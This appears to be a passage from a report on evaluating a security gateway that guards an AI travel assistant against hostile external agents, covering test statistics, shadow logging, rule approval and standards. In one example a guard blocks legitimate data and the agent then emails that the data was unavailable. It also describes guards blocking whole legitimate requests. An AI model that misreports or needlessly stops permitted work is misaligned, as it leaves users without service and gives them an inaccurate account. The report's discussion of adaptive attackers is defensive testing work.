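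| Run benign tasks | Honest bookings still work | Needs that the test companies never raised |
| Run fixed attacks | The gateway stops known attacks, and a new version does no worse than the last | New attacks |
| Run attackers who adapt to the gateway's replies | How much effort these attackers needed | What better attackers could do |
| Log decisions on real traffic without blocking | How often the gateway would interrupt real users | How agents behave after a block |

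The requirement "Protect the traveller's health information" is too vague to test. A testable version is "No message to the travel company names a medicine, a diagnosis or a clinic." Each requirement needs at least one example message that should pass and one that should fail. Writing these examples tends to expose disagreements, such as whether "needs a step-free room" counts as health information.

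A tester can look for traffic that bypasses the gateway by running a stand-in for the travel company that records everything it receives. Every message should match an entry in the gateway's log. The tester then switches the gateway off, and nothing more should arrive. The tester has to repeat this for each of the assistant's tools, because an email or search tool may have its own connection. The tester can use the same set-up to check whether the gateway fails open, letting messages through, when a guard does not respond.

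Marked data belongs to a fictional traveller and includes markers, which are strings that occur nowhere else, such as the name of an invented medicine. Using different markers in the calendar, the mailbox and the medical record shows where a leak came from. A marker found outside the gateway proves that data leaked. Finding none is only weak evidence that nothing did, because markers and patterns together caught only 18% of the leaks in AgentLeak's test set.

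The benign tasks should include honest companies that need sensitive information, such as an airline that requires a passport number. Testers should also run the tasks with the gateway off, and decide beforehand how much utility they are willing to lose. Kachuee and colleagues based their threshold on the confidence interval of the unguarded agents' score, which makes it easier to meet in a small test because the interval is wider. On ACIArena, which had only 99 benign tasks, unguarded agents scored 80.8% with a margin of 8.8 points, so a guardrail could lower the score by more than eight points and still pass.

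Rule writers shouldn't see all the fixed attacks, or they may write rules that stop only those. Testers should also use attackers who adapt, because some defences that stopped almost all fixed attacks failed over 90% of the time against such attackers. These attackers need the same replies, refusals and delays that a real company would get, and enough attempts to learn from them. Testers should run these attacks on a copy of the gateway with fictional data, and report how often they succeed for a given number of attempts.

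### Logging before blocking

In a logging mode such as MAS-Guard's shadow mode, builders can read every message the gateway would have stopped and count the false alarms. To estimate how many bad messages it missed, they also have to read a random sample of the messages it would have let through.

Shadow mode gives no protection, so builders should enforce simple limits, such as the €2,000 ceiling, from the first day. Shadow mode also can't show what happens after a refusal. An assistant might rephrase its request, give up or book the wrong hotel. Builders can find out by turning on one rule at a time for a small group of users, starting with rules that require confirmation.

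### Why one success rate isn't enough

Suppose testers compare two gateways, with these invented results:

| Count | Gateway A | Gateway B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked bookings in which the assistant attempted a harmful payment, out of 100 | 3 | 40 |
| Attacked bookings in which the payment went through, out of 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacked bookings that still gave the traveller the right trip, out of 100 | 90 | 45 |
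| Honest bookings that the gateway wrongly stopped, out of 100 | 3 | 3 |

Both gateways have an attack success rate of 2%, and both stop 3% of honest bookings. But with Gateway B, the company persuades the assistant in 40 bookings, and only the payment check protects most of those travellers, so a gap in that check would do far more damage than with Gateway A. A hostile company could also ruin more than half of the bookings it attacks without stealing anything, so testers need to measure utility under attack as well as on honest tasks.

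Kachuee and colleagues measured utility only on harmless tasks and left measuring legitimate work during an attack to future studies. They describe one attacked task, in which an agent had to research and summarise advances in quantum computing. Three defences stopped the malicious tool call, so all three got the same attack score. MAS-Guard blocked the whole request, and no tool ran. After ToolSafe stopped the malicious call, the agent never returned to its research. The third defence, which marked the outside text as untrusted, let the agent use one of the two tools it needed.

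Testers also have to check the result of a task, because an agent can complete the last step without doing what the user asked. In a harmless test, a user asked for an email listing the names of five departments. The guard model AgentDoG-1.5 blocked the internal message containing the names, and the agent sent an email saying the data was unavailable. Testers who only checked whether an email was sent would have counted this as a success.

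An attack success rate can also combine very different harms. MAS-Guard's overall rate counts malicious tool calls on ASB together with wasted reasoning on OverThink. An OverThink attack succeeds if the agent uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens as usual, and at least 256 more. Kachuee and colleagues warn that the rate doesn't measure severity. For the Berlin trip, testers should report payments, emails, cancellations and disclosures separately.

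### How many attacks a test needs

If 12 attacks all fail, the gateway may still be fairly weak. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with a test result. When none of n attempts succeeds, the upper end of the 95% interval is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

For 12 attempts, this is 3.84 / 15.84, or about 24%.

It takes about 300 attempts without a success to support a claim that the success rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The Wilson interval requires about 380 attempts because it allows for error in both directions.

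| Attempts, none successful | Upper limit, one-sided 95% calculation | Upper limit, 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 24% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

These limits assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the gateway will face. Three hundred rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks.

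Comparing two versions of a gateway takes even more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the attack success rate has doubled from 3% to 6%, testers need about 750 attacks on each version. Measuring the effect on utility also takes many tests. If agents complete about 80% of tasks, measuring how much the gateway changes that rate to within five percentage points takes about 500 tasks with the gateway on and 500 with it off. Measuring it to within two points takes about 3,000 of each. Testers can reduce these numbers by running the same tests in both conditions and comparing the results test by test.

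### The test of rules learned from less data

This arithmetic matters for the test of firewall rules learned from fewer conversations, in which Abdelnabi and colleagues ran 12 privacy attacks as well as 12 security attacks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Source of the rules | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No firewalls | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
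| Full set of examples, from two users | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| One user's examples | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| A quarter of the examples | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The paper describes the highest attack success rate with firewalls, 8.3%, as two of 24 attacks, but it is one of the 12 attacks in that class. The 95% Wilson interval for one success in 12 runs is 1.5% to 35%.

The test is good evidence that even rules learned from little data prevent many privacy attacks, since ten of 12 succeeded without firewalls, but it is too small to show that these rules work as well as the full set. In the much larger travel test, 7.8% of privacy attacks succeeded against the full rules. At that rate, 12 attacks would all fail about 38% of the time, and even at a true rate of 20%, they would all fail 7% of the time. The claim that protection "degrades gracefully" with less data may be right, but supporting it would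 take a few hundred attacks per rule set.

### When a benchmark can mislead

The prewritten criteria in the firewall tests left less to GPT-5's judgement as a grader than an open question would. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that ConVerse's results stayed stable with other judges. Still, a judge's errors matter more as successful attacks become rarer. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of those but also reports a success for 2% of failed attacks. The measured rate will be

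0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

About two-thirds of the reported successes would be false. A person should therefore read every reported success and a sample of the reported failures. Payments and sent emails don't need a judge, because testers can check the records.

In each firewall test, the same model played the assistant, the external agent and the user's environment. Abdelnabi and colleagues did this so that a difference in ability between the two sides couldn't explain an attack's success. But it also means that changing the model changes both the attacker and the assistant. The low success rate of security attacks in Claude Sonnet 4's tests might mean that the model resists manipulation well, or that it is bad at manipulating or tends to refuse to do it. Testing every model as the assistant against every model as the attacker would separate these explanations, and with four models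 this would require 16 combinations.

Testing a gateway with old models can overstate its benefit, because current assistants may resist some of the attacks without it. The firewall tests used models from 2025, and in the CaMeL tests, most of the measured benefit came from older models. Attacks that an older model wrote may also be too weak, and newer models may have been trained on public benchmarks. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can repeat the original comparison. Testers should measure current models with the gateway off and add new attacks that they don't publish.

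### Who approves a change to the rules

An AI model wrote MAS-Guard's test policies, but Kachuee and colleagues say developers must own, vet and maintain the policies in real deployments. For the Berlin trip, a workable arrangement would let users tighten any rule for themselves. Loosening a shared rule should require approval from someone who didn't propose the change and doesn't earn commission on bookings. The provider should be able to block a dangerous company immediately and review the decision afterwards.

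Learned rules need a closer review because no person chose them individually. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not correct their model-written abstraction rules by hand before testing them, so a review might improve on their results. The travel rules are short enough for a person to read in full. The reviewer should compare each permitted field with real records, since a field with a harmless name may contain detailed free text.

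The rules will also need new examples as companies and products change. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest getting them from supervised pilots, early users' conversations, customer service transcripts, and feedback from users who notice that an assistant shared too much or too little. If the model learns from live conversations, a hostile company could hold many in which handing over an employer's name looks routine, and the model might then write a rule that permits it. A person should approve examples before the model learns from them, and the new rules should run in shadow mode beside the old ones.

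A new guard model or assistant needs the same tests as a new rule, even if the policy hasn't changed, because the same checks can protect one model much less well than another. MAS-Guard's checks, for example, were much less effective with Grok-4.3.

### What to log and how long to keep it

Each entry in the gateway's log should include the versions of the rules and the guard model, so that investigators can reproduce a decision after either has changed. It should also record whether a user confirmed or overruled the decision.

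A gateway needs to keep some records longer than others. If the traveller books in March for August, a gateway that deletes everything after four weeks will no longer have the company's signed offer when the traveller arrives and finds that the hotel has three stars instead of the four promised. It could keep the offer and the payment approval until the period for refunds and claims has passed, but delete the rest of the conversation within weeks. It can keep entries without message text for longer, although a list of who booked with whom is still private.

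### Delay and cost per message

According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, each of the two firewalls adds one model call per turn, while the verifier takes less than a millisecond. A 15-turn conversation would therefore need 30 extra calls, which would add 30 seconds to the booking if each took one second and they ran one after another. That delay hardly matters for a trip next month, but the traveler could miss a fare that is selling quickly. Abdelnabi and colleagues used frontier models for both firewalls and expect that smaller, specially trained ones could be faster and cheaper.

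Running checks in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. MAS-Guard runs its local experts this way, so the wait is only as long as the slowest expert takes, but the owner still pays to run all of them.

How much each check reads also affects the cost. Suppose a conversation has 40 messages of 200 tokens each. A guard that reads only the current message processes 8,000 tokens in total, not counting its rules. One that rereads the whole conversation for every message processes

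200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 164,000 tokens

That is about 20 times as many. MAS-Guard's local experts keep at most the latest 16 messages, which would reduce the total to 104,000, but they could then miss an attack spread over a longer conversation. A gateway could instead use the check that needs less computation on every message and read the full conversation only before a payment or a sensitive disclosure.

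### What OWASP asks for

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used security guidance, includes insecure communication between agents among the ten main risks for AI agents. OWASP (2025) drew up the list with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The developer Will Velida, in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, quotes its nine guidelines on this risk, which ask for:

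- encrypted channels on which both agents prove their identity
- signed messages, with checks for hidden or altered instructions
- timestamps and single-use numbers, so that nobody can replay an old message
- no weak or outdated ways of communicating, with gateways enforcing versions and capabilities
- padded messages and irregular timing, where feasible, to hide patterns in the traffic
- a fixed list of protocol versions, with no downgrades
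- authenticated discovery and routing
- registries that vouch for agents, with signed agent cards and continuing verification
- typed message formats that name the intended recipient

Most of these make sure a message is genuine, recent and unaltered. They would stop an impostor from resending last month's price, but a dishonest travel company could follow nearly all of them. Typed formats and the checks for hidden instructions do more against manipulation, though according to the guidelines, agents may still interpret the same message differently.

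The first guideline includes end-to-end encryption, which can also conflict with using a gateway. To read the messages, the gateway has to be the endpoint on the user's side, and it then needs a separate protected connection to the assistant.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* for controls inside an agent's runtime. It defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies use them, so that one policy can work across several frameworks, which could save developers from building a separate integration for each. The standard won't help with the travel company's agent unless the company gives the user's side access to its hooks.

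### What NIST has published

NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The project's page, updated in October 2026, lists multi-agent systems as a proposed use case, but the only draft outline it offers covers predictive AI. Builders therefore can't yet test a gateway against a finished NIST overlay for agents that communicate.

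NIST has also addressed agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series on identity, authentication and authorisation.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is more relevant to running a gateway day to day. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They include validating and securing monitors, retaining evidence, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. This definition could cover an assistant that leaked the medication list unprompted, but would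 not cover one that leaked it on the travel company's instructions. A gateway's operator needs an incident plan that covers both kinds of leak.
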